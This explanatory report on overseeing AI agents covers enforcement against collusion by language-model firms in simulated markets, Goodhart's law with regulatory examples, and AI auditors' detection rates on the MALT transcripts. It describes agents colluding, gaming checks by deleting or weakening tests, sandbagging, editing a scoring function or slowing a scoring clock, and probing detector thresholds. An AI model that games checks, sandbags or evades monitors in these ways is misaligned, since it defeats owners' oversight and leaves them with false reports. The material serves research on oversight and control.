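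In a companion theory paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain the difference between the regimes using a grammar of institutions developed by Elinor Ostrom and Sue Crawford. In this grammar, a norm states who must do what and when, and a rule adds an "or else". On this view, the written notice is a norm, which binds only agents already disposed to follow it, and the graph turns it into a rule. The paper also compares simpler and more complex graphs. A graph with only two standings, active and suspended, is easy to understand but gives a small pricing anomaly the same response as a cartel. Extra standings allow milder responses but add more settings to get right and more room for loopholes.

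### What changed

The experimenters used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each playing against a copy of itself and against each of the others. Each of these six pairings played 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

The experimenters assigned each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by comparing two statistics with their competitive levels. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a good, so an equal split between two firms gives 0.5 and a monopoly gives 1. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two goods. A run reaches tier 4 if, for instance, specialisation is more than 150% above the competitive level.

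The average tier was 3.1 without governance, 3.0 with the written prohibition and 1.8 with the institution. Half the ungoverned runs were severe, compared with 44.4% under the prohibition and 5.6% under the institution. Some signs of collusion remained under the institution, where 24.4% of runs still reached tier 3 or 4 and none were at tier 0.

| Pairing | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Outside enforcement |
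|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in every pairing. A test that counts each pairing once gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairings. The prohibition lowered the tier noticeably for Grok-4 Fast but raised it for GPT-5 Mini, so it produced no reliable gain.

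The institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines over its 90 runs. It imposed at least one sanction in 81 of them, with the first coming around round five on average. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 other requests for suspension because the coordination had not lasted long enough. If the threat alone had deterred the agents, there would have been little to punish. With nearly five fines per run, agents either kept colluding until the penalties mounted or set off the detector while competing. The experiment can't show which happened because it included no firms known to be competing honestly.

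### When does a penalty deter?

Let π<sub>C</sub> be a firm's expected profit per round from dividing the market and π<sub>N</sub> its expected profit from competing. The rent from collusion is the difference, Δπ = π<sub>C</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>. If enforcement strikes with probability p and costs the firm S, a colluding firm expects π<sub>C</sub> − pS. Colluding stops paying once this is no more than π<sub>N</sub>, which gives

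pS ≥ Δπ

AgentCity's condition for deposits has the same form. If colluding earns the firm an extra 5 a round and the penalty is 30, a 25% chance of punishment costs the firm 7.5 on average, so colluding does not pay. With the same penalty, colluding becomes profitable once the chance falls below one in six. At 15%, for example, the average cost is 4.5.

The companion paper's version leaves out p, the probability that a violation is sanctioned, and requires only that the sanction S exceed the largest gain from breaking the rule. That is enough if every violation is sanctioned. In practice, an agent may find it much easier to lower p than to influence S, because it can change how its behaviour looks.

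The same calculation applies to the experiment's fines. A firm that fully divides the market earns 1,800 a round, 356 more than it otherwise would. The first level of fine takes 630 of the 1,800, so it deters only if the chance of a fine is at least 56% each round. The third level takes all 1,800, so a 20% chance is enough. The detector could reach these rates because every quantity in the market was public.

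In real enforcement, mistaken punishment and delay make the condition harder to meet. If honest firms also face a 10% chance of the penalty of 30, colluding raises the risk by only 15 percentage points. That adds 4.5 to the expected penalty, which is less than the rent of 5, so the penalty no longer deters collusion. As for delay, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define p over a monitoring window but Δπ over a single round. If the window lasts four rounds, a colluding firm collects a rent of 20 before it faces an expected penalty of 7.5.

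The gain from collusion also depends on who is in the market. In a price-setting game, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36% above it with three and only 3% above it with five. A fine large enough to deter two firms may be too small for three, so somebody has to check again that the sanctions exceed the gains whenever the market changes. The companion paper argues that designers need to verify a governance graph only once, however many agents join, because the graph itself stays the same, but that argument doesn't cover this part of the check.

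### Did the market become more competitive?

The tiers are based entirely on concentration and specialisation, which are also two of the Oracle's four signals. The experiment therefore shows that agents reduce a statistic when a program fines them for it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report prices or consumer surplus, so we can't tell whether the agents also stopped exploiting their customers.

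The tiers can be wrong in both directions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that Lin's agents often settled near 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, each with a different good, the run counts as severe collusion because each firm is so specialised. But together they supply 85 units of each good at a price of 57.5, which is better for customers than the competitive price of about 63.

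Suppose each firm makes 36 units of the good that costs it less to make and 24 of the other. Together they make 60 units of each good, so customers pay 70, the same price as if the firms had divided the market. Each firm earns 1,560, more than it would by competing. But concentration and specialisation are both slightly below their competitive levels, so the run receives tier 0. Agents that switched from dividing the market to restricting output in this way would therefore appear from their tier to have stopped colluding entirely. The Oracle's signals for firms that move together or stay too alike might catch this arrangement, depending on their thresholds.

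There is no direct evidence that the agents gamed the rules. Average concentration under the institution is suspicious, though, because it works out to about 0.63, just within the limit of 0.65 that a firm must meet to get relief from penalties. The sample notices do not state this limit, but they include a count of the firm's clean rounds, so an agent could find the limit by trial and error. The average could also fall just within the limit by chance, since it covers 90 quite varied runs.

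The fall in profits is limited evidence that the firms behaved differently. The two firms' combined profit per run fell by 16%, from 79,829 without governance to 66,815 under the institution, but part of this fall came from fines. At 4.7 fines a run, the $200 minimum alone accounts for about $950 of the $13,014, and the larger fines took a whole round's profit. It is also unclear whether the ungoverned firms made excessive profits. Their total equals 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. One published notice is from round 25, so the runs lasted at least that long. If they stopped there, the firms earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, but if they lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less. The reported "profit excess" of 26.6 doesn't settle this because it appears to come from dividing a whole run's profit by the competitive profit for one round.

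Lin and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by measuring division and consumer surplus separately. Adding consumer surplus to the comparison of regimes would take little extra work, since the simulation already records every price and quantity.

### Was it the fines or the notices?

Besides the threat of fines, agents under the institution received notices each round stating whether they were under review, that they should diversify across goods, and how many more clean rounds they needed. Agents under the written prohibition read the same general text every time. It included an instruction to set whatever quantities maximised their firm's profit, which conflicts with a ban on specialising when specialising is profitable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also screened several versions of the institution for their effect on severe collusion before fixing one and collecting fresh runs,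 but did not do the same for the prohibition. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of clearer instructions.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) offers some evidence from a different task, in which pairs of agents check each other's code. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only if it has seen the complete log, but the log never fits through the channel between them, so the agent should always reject. Accepting usually earns more reward, and the pairs come to accept each other's work anyway. Cahyono let this habit form and then deducted 10 points for every improper acceptance, with certain detection, so that accepting never earned more than rejecting. Even so, joint acceptance over the next four episodes only fell from 83% to 66% with GPT-6-Luna, a drop too inconsistent to be significant, and barely changed with DeepSeek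 V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

When an audit message also named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's acceptance rate dropped to 19%, but the other two models still accepted in more than 80% of episodes. The deterrence condition relies on agents working out what a penalty is for and recalculating, which these agents often did not do. Removing the cause worked for all three models. Once Cahyono let complete logs through, agents that had been colluding accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

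### Other tests of outside enforcement

No exact replication of the Cournot experiment has appeared, but its finding on prohibitions has independent support from *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper on agents that choose prices instead of quantities. In that paper, DeepSeek-R1 agents kept prices high even when their prompts told them not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents' written reasoning towards collusion or competition without another language model detecting the difference. An enforcer that relied on reading the agents' reasoning could therefore miss collusion, whereas the Oracle monitors only what the firms produce.

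Written rules worked better in other studies. Keppo and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered their prices, although GPT-5-mini's average tier rose under the prohibition in the Cournot experiment. The two results are compatible if a prohibition can lower prices while leaving the firms specialised, which is another reason for both experiments to report prices. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), which covers 5,280 episodes, a constitutional prompt and an external guard both reduced violations to zero. A guard that examined only the immediate situation let through 22 "laundering" failures, but one that also tracked where things came from prevented them. A written rule may be enough when breaking it brings little benefit, and it probably becomes less reliable as the benefit grows, but no experiment has yet varied the benefit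 systematically while holding the rest constant.

Outside enforcement looks strongest where it can refuse an act outright. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated mining settlement in which a ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the world and refuses invalid ones. They then reset the inhabitants' memories mid-task, fed them false testimony and replaced all of them with a language model. Productivity changed greatly, but the ledger's guarantees held in every trial. Inhabitants who trusted one false report made 5,455 invalid attempts because of it, and the ledger accepted none. The guarantee against false claims of finished work had an easier test, because all 2,581 of the language model's claims to have finished work were true. Marsden and colleagues caution that none of their agents was looking for a way around the settlement's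 rules.

The Cournot agents had little opportunity to look for loopholes. They could adapt only through the notes they kept during a run, whereas a commercial agent might go through thousands of rounds of training against the same detector. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they propose testing their graphs for such loopholes. Their market also had only two firms, which could not talk to each other and were not offered leniency for reporting a partner. The experiment did not include an enforcer that took bribes or misread the rules.

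Its evidence was also unusually good, because the simulation itself records sales, so a firm in this market cannot sell 60 units and report 40. In the software-maintenance service, by contrast, the worker describes its own change, so the agent facing the penalty supplies part of the evidence. The owner can set S as high as she likes, but p depends partly on what the worker chooses to write.

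## Why do agents learn to satisfy a check instead of its purpose?

A worker agent can learn to game a check without resenting it or even recognising it as a check. If training reinforces whatever won approval in the past, and gaming won approval with less effort than honest work, the worker will drift towards gaming. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Social scientists described the same problem among people long before language models existed.

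### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s, central banks set themselves targets for the money supply. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74 might have weakened many statistical relationships, but that the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. This led him to remark, as a humorous aside at a 1975 conference in Sydney, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. People now usually apply the remark to any measure that becomes a target.

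The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that he arguably did so before Goodhart. Campbell's law says that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

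Campbell's examples included police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers inflated that share by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Judging departments this way also corrupted the justice system, which was worse. In a plea bargain, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the department's unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed.

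The maintenance service can suffer both kinds of damage. If the worker deletes failing tests, the owner loses a useful measure. If the worker also stops repairing faults that no test covers, her customers get worse service than they did before she started measuring.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Only one of them needs an agent that works against the check.

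Regressional Goodhart comes from luck. A score reflects true quality plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. If the owner tries twenty workers for a month and keeps the one with the best pass rate, that worker is probably good but probably also drew easy faults. If quality and luck follow bell curves of equal width, a worker that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average in quality. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but the owner still gets a better worker than she would by choosing at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that this is the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount the high ones.

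In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works in ordinary cases and fails in extreme ones. For example, a wind gauge that under-reads in very strong winds predicts storm damage well only up to its design limit. In the maintenance service, short repairs may be safer than long ones across the range that programmers normally write, so the reviewer comes to prefer short ones. But a worker that generates a thousand candidate repairs and submits the shortest one that passes has left that range, and the repair it submits may be a single line that hides the error message.

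Causal Goodhart occurs when the person using a measure intervenes in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. Suppose the owner notices that programs with many automated tests rarely fail, and tells the worker to add 500 tests to every program. If those programs were reliable because careful programmers wrote them, and careful programmers also tend to write many tests, the new tests may do little for reliability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

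Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by where those goals come from. Sometimes the agent already wanted something else and exploits the check to get it. For example, a worker from an outside firm that charges by the visit might learn that the owner hires based on pass rates, and offer repairs that pass today but need another visit next month. In other cases, the reward itself creates the motive. They call these cobra effects, after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. It is a cobra effect when a worker deletes a failing test only because approval depends on passing the tests.

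These mechanisms often occur together, but they have different remedies, so the owner needs to know which one she is facing. She can correct for luck by discounting scores, and for extremes by refusing repairs unlike any the reviewer has seen. She can find out whether tests cause reliability by adding them to a few programs first. None of this is enough against an adversarial worker, which can respond to each correction. If she refuses one-line repairs, for example, it can pad the same repair to ten lines.

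### The effort that nobody measures

A proxy can also do damage when nobody falsifies anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an agent that divides its effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing to teach the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the test measured basic skills accurately.

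In their model, the burden of work on the agent depends on its total effort, and it will do a certain amount willingly without a bonus. Suppose the worker agent will put in 10 units of effort without one. It divides this effort between making the tests pass and keeping the program easy to understand and change, but the owner can measure only the first. The value of the work is the two amounts multiplied together, so a program that lacks either is worthless. Without a bonus, the worker doesn't mind how it splits its effort, so it follows the owner's instruction to put 5 units into each and produces a value of 25. If she now offers a bonus for passing tests, the worker loses some bonus for every unit it spends on clarity. It may increase its total effort to 14 units, but it will put all 14 into the tests, and the value falls to 14 × 0 = 0.

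The paper proves that the best bonus in this extreme case is zero, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. This may explain why home-renovation contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since a homeowner can easily measure delay but not attention to detail.

Usually, one task displaces another only partly. The best reward for measured effort then depends on this difference:

value of one more unit of measured effort − (value of a unit of unmeasured effort × units displaced)

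For example, suppose a unit of effort on testing is worth 3 to the owner and a unit of effort on clarity is worth 4. If each unit of testing displaces half a unit of clarity, the net gain is 3 − 2 = 1, so some reward for testing is worthwhile, though noisy measurement and an agent's dislike of risk both make the best reward smaller. If it displaces three quarters of a unit, the net gain is zero. If it displaces a whole unit, the owner loses 1 and should discourage testing. Testing can also make it easier to keep the program clear, in which case rewarding it increases both.

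Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is for the principal to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, then give strong rewards only in the first. The owner could have one agent repair faults for a score and another maintain the program's structure without a score. This works only if the tasks are separable, but a hurried repair can damage the structure the other agent maintains.

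The zero-bonus result also assumes that the agent does useful work without a bonus and follows instructions when it has no reason to prefer one task, as many teachers would. For an AI agent, a bonus corresponds to whatever its training rewards or its owner selects for. Paying a fixed wage corresponds to leaving a quantity out of both the training reward and the owner's selection. Whether the agent still does the unscored work carefully depends on its earlier training.

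### When gaming becomes the cheaper choice

Unlike honest work, gaming a check usually takes most of its effort at the start. An agent must first discover how to fool the check, which may be hard, but it can then reuse the trick with little effort.

Suppose that honest work takes the worker 2 units of effort per point of score, while gaming takes 1 unit per point plus 10 units to discover how to do it. To reach a target of 8 points, honest work takes 16 units and gaming takes 10 + 8 = 18, so the worker does the job properly. At a target of 12 points, honest work takes 24 units and gaming takes 22, so the worker games the check. The two take equal effort at 10 points. An owner who raises the target from 8 to 12 to get better repairs therefore gets a higher score but worse repairs.

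| Target | Honest work | Gaming alone | Gaming when ten agents share the discovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 8 | 14 | 5 |
| 8 points | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| 12 points | 24 | 22 | 13 |

When ten agents share the effort of discovering a trick, each spends 1 unit instead of 10. Reaching a target of 8 points then takes 9 units of effort by gaming and 16 by honest work, and gaming takes less effort at any target above 1 point. The same happens if one agent uses its trick against ten identical checks.

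Penalties must be larger when agents share a discovery. A lone agent saves 2 by gaming at a target of 12, so an expected penalty above 2 makes honest work the better choice. An agent that splits the effort of discovery with nine others saves 11, so the expected penalty must exceed 11. If the auditor catches one gamed repair in ten, the penalty for each one caught must rise from just over 20 to just over 110.

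A mistake is also hard to reverse. Once a lone worker has spent 10 units of effort finding the trick, the owner cannot restore honest work by lowering the target to 8, because gaming then takes 8 units and honest work takes 16. She has to change the check so the trick stops working, or add a penalty of her own.

The example assumes that an agent compares its options and picks the one that takes less effort, but the agents in Cahyono's code-checking experiment often didn't. An agent can learn to game a check while gaming is easy and keep doing it when it no longer is.

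### Air monitors that run one day in six

The best-measured example of gaming in regulation comes from air pollution in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to decide whether each county meets the national limits. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads. Monitoring particles involves manual work, and in 1993 the EPA put the cost of a site at about $41,000 a year for daily monitoring and $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. Many sites therefore measured only every sixth day, on dates that the EPA published a year ahead. At these sites, the check covered pollution only on those dates, although its purpose was clean air every day.

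Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the five days in six when monitors on the ground were off. The satellite estimates the particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. Its readings near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013 showed that pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The weather does not follow a six-day cycle, so the difference is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring schedule.

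Two comparisons support this explanation. The gap disappeared after a monitor was retired, although the official calendar continued. The gap was also absent around more than 800 monitors for other pollutants, most of which followed the same schedule but had no legal limits.

The average gap is small because most counties were at little risk of exceeding the limit most of the time. The gap rose above 7% when a county's fine-particle pollution in the previous month had exceeded the level of the annual limit, and disappeared when pollution was far below it. Factories rarely have last month's official readings, but local governments do, and Zou found evidence that some of them contributed to the gap. Cities issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy on days of bad air. Across 6,232 warnings, cities were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day.

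More frequent monitoring seemed to help. At sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap below 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found larger gaps using later data and a different measure, which combined satellite readings with ground monitors and weather. Between 2014 and 2020, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when the every-third-day monitors were off and about 4% higher when daily monitors were off.

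The figure for daily monitors is harder to interpret than Zou's, because a daily monitor has no scheduled days off. When one is off, someone may have switched it off to avoid a bad reading, or the conditions that polluted the air may also have stopped the monitor. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests for deliberate shutdowns by checking whether monitors go off when bad air is expected. An EPA office screened 1,343 fine-particle sites and found 79 that were off more often on highly polluted days. The inspector general's staff stressed that their own results did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site.

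They recommended two changes, and the EPA agreed to both. It has restricted distribution of the schedule and plans to screen the monitors regularly against other measurements. The evaluation came too early to measure the effects. Restricting the schedule makes future dates harder to anticipate, but the gaming lasted so long because nobody routinely measured the air by any means other than the monitors, and the screening addresses that problem.

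Seeing a monitor's readings can help a polluter avoid detection as much as knowing the monitor's schedule. In 2017 Texas gave a regulated company near real-time readings from a monitor, at five-minute intervals. According to a press report cited by the EPA Office of Inspector General, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and reduce the pollution detected at a nearby monitor. A worker agent that sees its test score after every attempt can adjust its work in much the same way, raising the score without necessarily doing the task better.

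Zou compares the air-monitoring pattern to cheating on vehicle emissions tests, as in the Volkswagen scandal. The proxy there was a car's emissions during testing, which were lower than its normal emissions. In both cases, detecting the difference required a measurement outside the official test.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital that can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more capital. Under model-based regulation, banks estimate the risk with their own statistical models. The bank therefore produces the proxy for risk by which it is regulated, and it gains if that number is low.

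*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examined individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk. Banks with more to gain underreported more, and large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. The researchers could detect this only by waiting to see which borrowers defaulted. In the earlier working-paper version, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. A bank that reports that 1% of its borrowers will default when 2% do has reported half the risk. Because model-based regulation was introduced in stages, the researchers could also compare loans made under it with loans made under the old approach. Loans made under the models defaulted more often, even though the models assigned them significantly lower risk.

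International regulators responded to the financial crisis by drafting a revised framework that kept the models and added requirements. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues argued that each requirement might make sense individually but that more complexity was unlikely to make banks safer, and they favoured simpler, more transparent rules. Their evidence that the models failed is stronger than their evidence that simpler rules would work better, since banks can also game a simple rule, for example by choosing the riskiest loans within a category that the rule treats as uniform.

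The maintenance service would have the same arrangement if the worker labelled each of its own changes as low or high risk and the reviewer read only the high-risk ones closely. The worker could then avoid a close reading by labelling a change low-risk. The owner could follow Behn and colleagues by checking, some months later, how many changes labelled low-risk had caused a failure.

### Teaching the answers

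Campbell's clearest case of gaming in schools came from Texarkana, where a programme for undereducated children paid private contractors according to each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. They argued in their defence that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that test, which was literally true. An outside evaluator uncovered the practice. In a later, similar programme in Seattle, the teachers' union acted as watchdog.

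A single teacher can do the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to statewide basic skills tests to improve her own performance rating. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators of achievement while teachers aimed at general competence, but lost that value once teachers aimed at the scores. He also noted that people still disagreed about whether teachers could acceptably coach pupils on similar questions from other tests. It is also unclear where gaming begins in the maintenance service. A worker that writes special code for the exact invoice in a test is plainly gaming, but one that studies the test suite to learn which kinds of invoice matter may simply be doing its job.

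### How AI agents differ from firms and schools

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out adversarial Goodhart because the language models it studied were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. The paper expected that this could change and warned against extrapolating its results if it did. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems showed that models can now manipulate a proxy deliberately. The hundreds of agents involved shared the effort of discovering how to do it.

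In the human cases, counties gamed the monitors when close to the limit, and banks underreported risk when they gained most from it. An owner should likewise expect gaming where a small increase in score makes a large difference to the worker, such as just below the approval threshold. The score will probably look normal, since in each case people discovered the gaming by comparing the official measure with satellite data, a record of defaults or an outside evaluation.

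Agents are likely to discover tricks more easily than firms. A county gets a reading every sixth day and can't rerun a week to test a different combination of factory closures. A worker agent with access to the tests can try thousands of variations in an afternoon. It can find a trick without planning to cheat, because a search for anything that passes will find a flaw in the tests if the flaw is easier to reach than a correct fix.

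Agents can also share tricks more easily than counties can. One county's trick may not suit another with different industries, and passing it on creates witnesses. Agents can send each other a trick in a message, and copies of one model don't need a message, because they all have whatever the model learned in training. A thousand copies run for different owners may all delete the same kind of test. The discovery cost of 10 in the example is then 0.01 per copy.

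However, owners can investigate more effectively than the EPA can. Zou had to infer what retired monitors had been preventing, because nobody can observe the same site on the same day with and without a monitor. An owner can come much closer to that comparison by giving two copies of the worker the same faulty program, showing the test suite to only one, and comparing the repairs. She can also read a complete log and find every test the worker has deleted, whereas no such log exists for a county's emissions. This advantage shrinks if agents learn to behave differently when they suspect a trial, or if the log omits the reasons for their actions.

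An owner can also retrain or replace an agent, which can remove a trick from every copy at once. No regulator can do that with a trick known to a whole industry. But retraining needs a measure of success too. If the owner rewards the worker whenever the auditor finds nothing wrong, she rewards both honest repairs and deletions that the auditor misses. The worker may stop deleting tests and start weakening them instead.

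### When is a gamed proxy better than none?

The air monitors suggest that measurement can still be useful despite Goodhart's law. Zou followed 490 sites whose every-sixth-day monitors were retired and compared them with sites in the same state that kept theirs. After a monitor was retired, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and hardly changed on the others. So polluters had been cutting their emissions on monitored days, rather than moving them to unmonitored ones, and they stopped doing so once nobody was measuring.

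Even badly gamed monitors seem to have made the air slightly cleaner. While they ran, pollution at these sites was about 2.1% lower on one day in six, an average reduction of roughly 0.35%. Zou's direct estimate of the overall rise in pollution after the monitors were retired was 0.87%, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The bank models had a worse record, because they replaced an older approach that did not rely on the banks' own estimates. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and had less capital behind them. The models did worse than the monitors partly because a county had to make the air cleaner for a day to lower a pollution reading, while a bank only had to produce a different number to lower a risk estimate. A proxy is more useful when even the easiest way to game it achieves part of its purpose. A worker that writes special code for the invoice in a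 test at least gets that invoice right, while one that deletes the test fixes no invoices.

A gamed proxy can also improve behaviour and still mislead the people who read it. The inspector general's staff calculated that if official readings reflected the pollution on days when the monitors were off, 18% of the sites with worse air on those days would no longer show that their area met the standard. People in such areas may go without the stricter controls that accurate readings would bring.

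The owner faces a similar trade-off, because a gamed check can help if she adds it to her own inspection but do harm if she uses it as a replacement. Suppose that 20 of every 100 repairs are faulty without any check. She introduces a test-based review, and the worker fixes 12 of the 20 properly and games the tests on the other 8. The review has cut faulty repairs from 20 to 8. But if she previously inspected repairs herself and caught 15 of the 20, and she stops because every repair now passes, faulty repairs rise from 5 to 8.

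How hard agents optimise the measure also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a measure too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. If large discrepancies are extremely rare, the excess optimisation wastes effort. If they are less rare, so that the distribution of discrepancies has a long tail, the highest scores can come from cases where the measure is badly wrong, and selecting for those scores makes the true result worse.

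An owner who cannot rule out such cases has a reason to ask for a good score rather than the best one available. In the cost example, a worker acting alone earns 8 points through honest work when the target is 8, but earns all 12 by gaming the check when the target is 12. A modest target no longer prevents gaming once the workers share what they find.

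## How accurately can AI systems audit other AI systems?

An agent's transcript is the full log of its work, including its messages, its commands, their results and often the reasoning it writes for itself. Few owners have time to read it all, so some have another model do it. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI has a model review about 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, around 30 minutes after it occurs. Anthropic's review has several layers, and people there read roughly thirty summaries a week.

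An AI auditor typically receives a transcript and a description of the misconduct to look for. It returns a suspicion score, say from 0 to 10, with a reason. Transcripts that score above a threshold go to a person, who decides what happened. Lowering the threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more proper conduct, so describing an auditor's accuracy takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of misconduct that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of proper conduct that it flags. Either number means little alone, since an auditor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

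### The MALT transcripts

Measuring these rates requires transcripts for which somebody already knows the right answer. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, built one such collection, *MALT* (2025), from 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. Its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 by hand, judging 1,014 benign and finding some behaviour of concern in the other 1,676. METR presumes the rest are benign but estimates that this is wrong for about 6% of them.

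The collection focuses on reward hacking and sandbagging. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability, for example to make evaluators underestimate its dangerous skills. METR groups sabotage and disguised refusals with sandbagging.

The 103 examples of reward hacking occurred naturally. METR found them by following up improbable scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and a person then reviewed each one. Most of the sandbagging is staged, because METR looked for severe natural cases and found none. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught. The model's reasoning often mentioned this instruction, so METR had a second model edit those passages. For example, the second model changed "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR made 1,505 such runs.

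METR tested the auditors on transcripts split into chunks, and repeated the first five messages in every chunk so that the auditor knew the task. It compared auditors at a false positive rate of 5%, which was about as many false alarms as its researchers could look into during an evaluation. At that rate, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

METR also hid the agents' reasoning from the auditors. This lowered the detection of sandbagging but made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, though few of the reward-hacking transcripts included reasoning. Cheating on a programming task is visible in the agent's code, but an agent that holds back may reveal its intention only in its reasoning.

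Some of the misses were basic. An agent told to make a program faster instead slowed the clock used for scoring, so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. The agent described this in a code comment. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, still gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A specific, confident reason is therefore poor evidence that the auditor noticed the relevant line. Auditors also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so lowering the threshold from 8 to 4 may catch almost no additional cases.

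### Newer auditors on the same transcripts

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran METR's tests with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two of the original auditors. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system for solving programming problems, but it edited the scoring function to always give a passing grade. Every auditor recognised this, which was easy because o3 had written in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct.

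Compared with METR's 87% and 78%, the newer models were considerably better at detecting reward hacking but barely better at detecting sandbagging. A likely explanation is that a more capable auditor understands more of the code it reads but cannot find an intention that nobody wrote down. Some of the improvement on reward hacking may also be due to the newer models having seen the transcripts in training, since METR published 7,179 of them in 2025.

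The 80% detection rate for sandbagging is probably too high for real cases. It measures how often auditors recognise a model that is following an instruction to sandbag, after an editor has removed references to the instruction. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might imitate a weaker model and write nothing incriminating. METR thinks a single transcript may never reveal this kind of sandbagging, and suggests comparing a model's performance across different tasks.

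Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to classify the transcripts. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they stayed close to METR's wording to keep the comparison fair. An owner who uses such a model should count each refusal as an unaudited transcript. If her software treats a missing score as a clean one, the audit may stop working without anyone noticing.

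### Why most flags can be wrong

A 95% detection rate with a 5% false positive rate would be a good result on METR's test. Suppose an auditor with those rates reviews 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% contain misconduct. It catches 950 of the 1,000 bad transcripts, but it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. Only 950 of its 5,900 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

The auditor is equally accurate in every row of the table below, and only the amount of misconduct changes.

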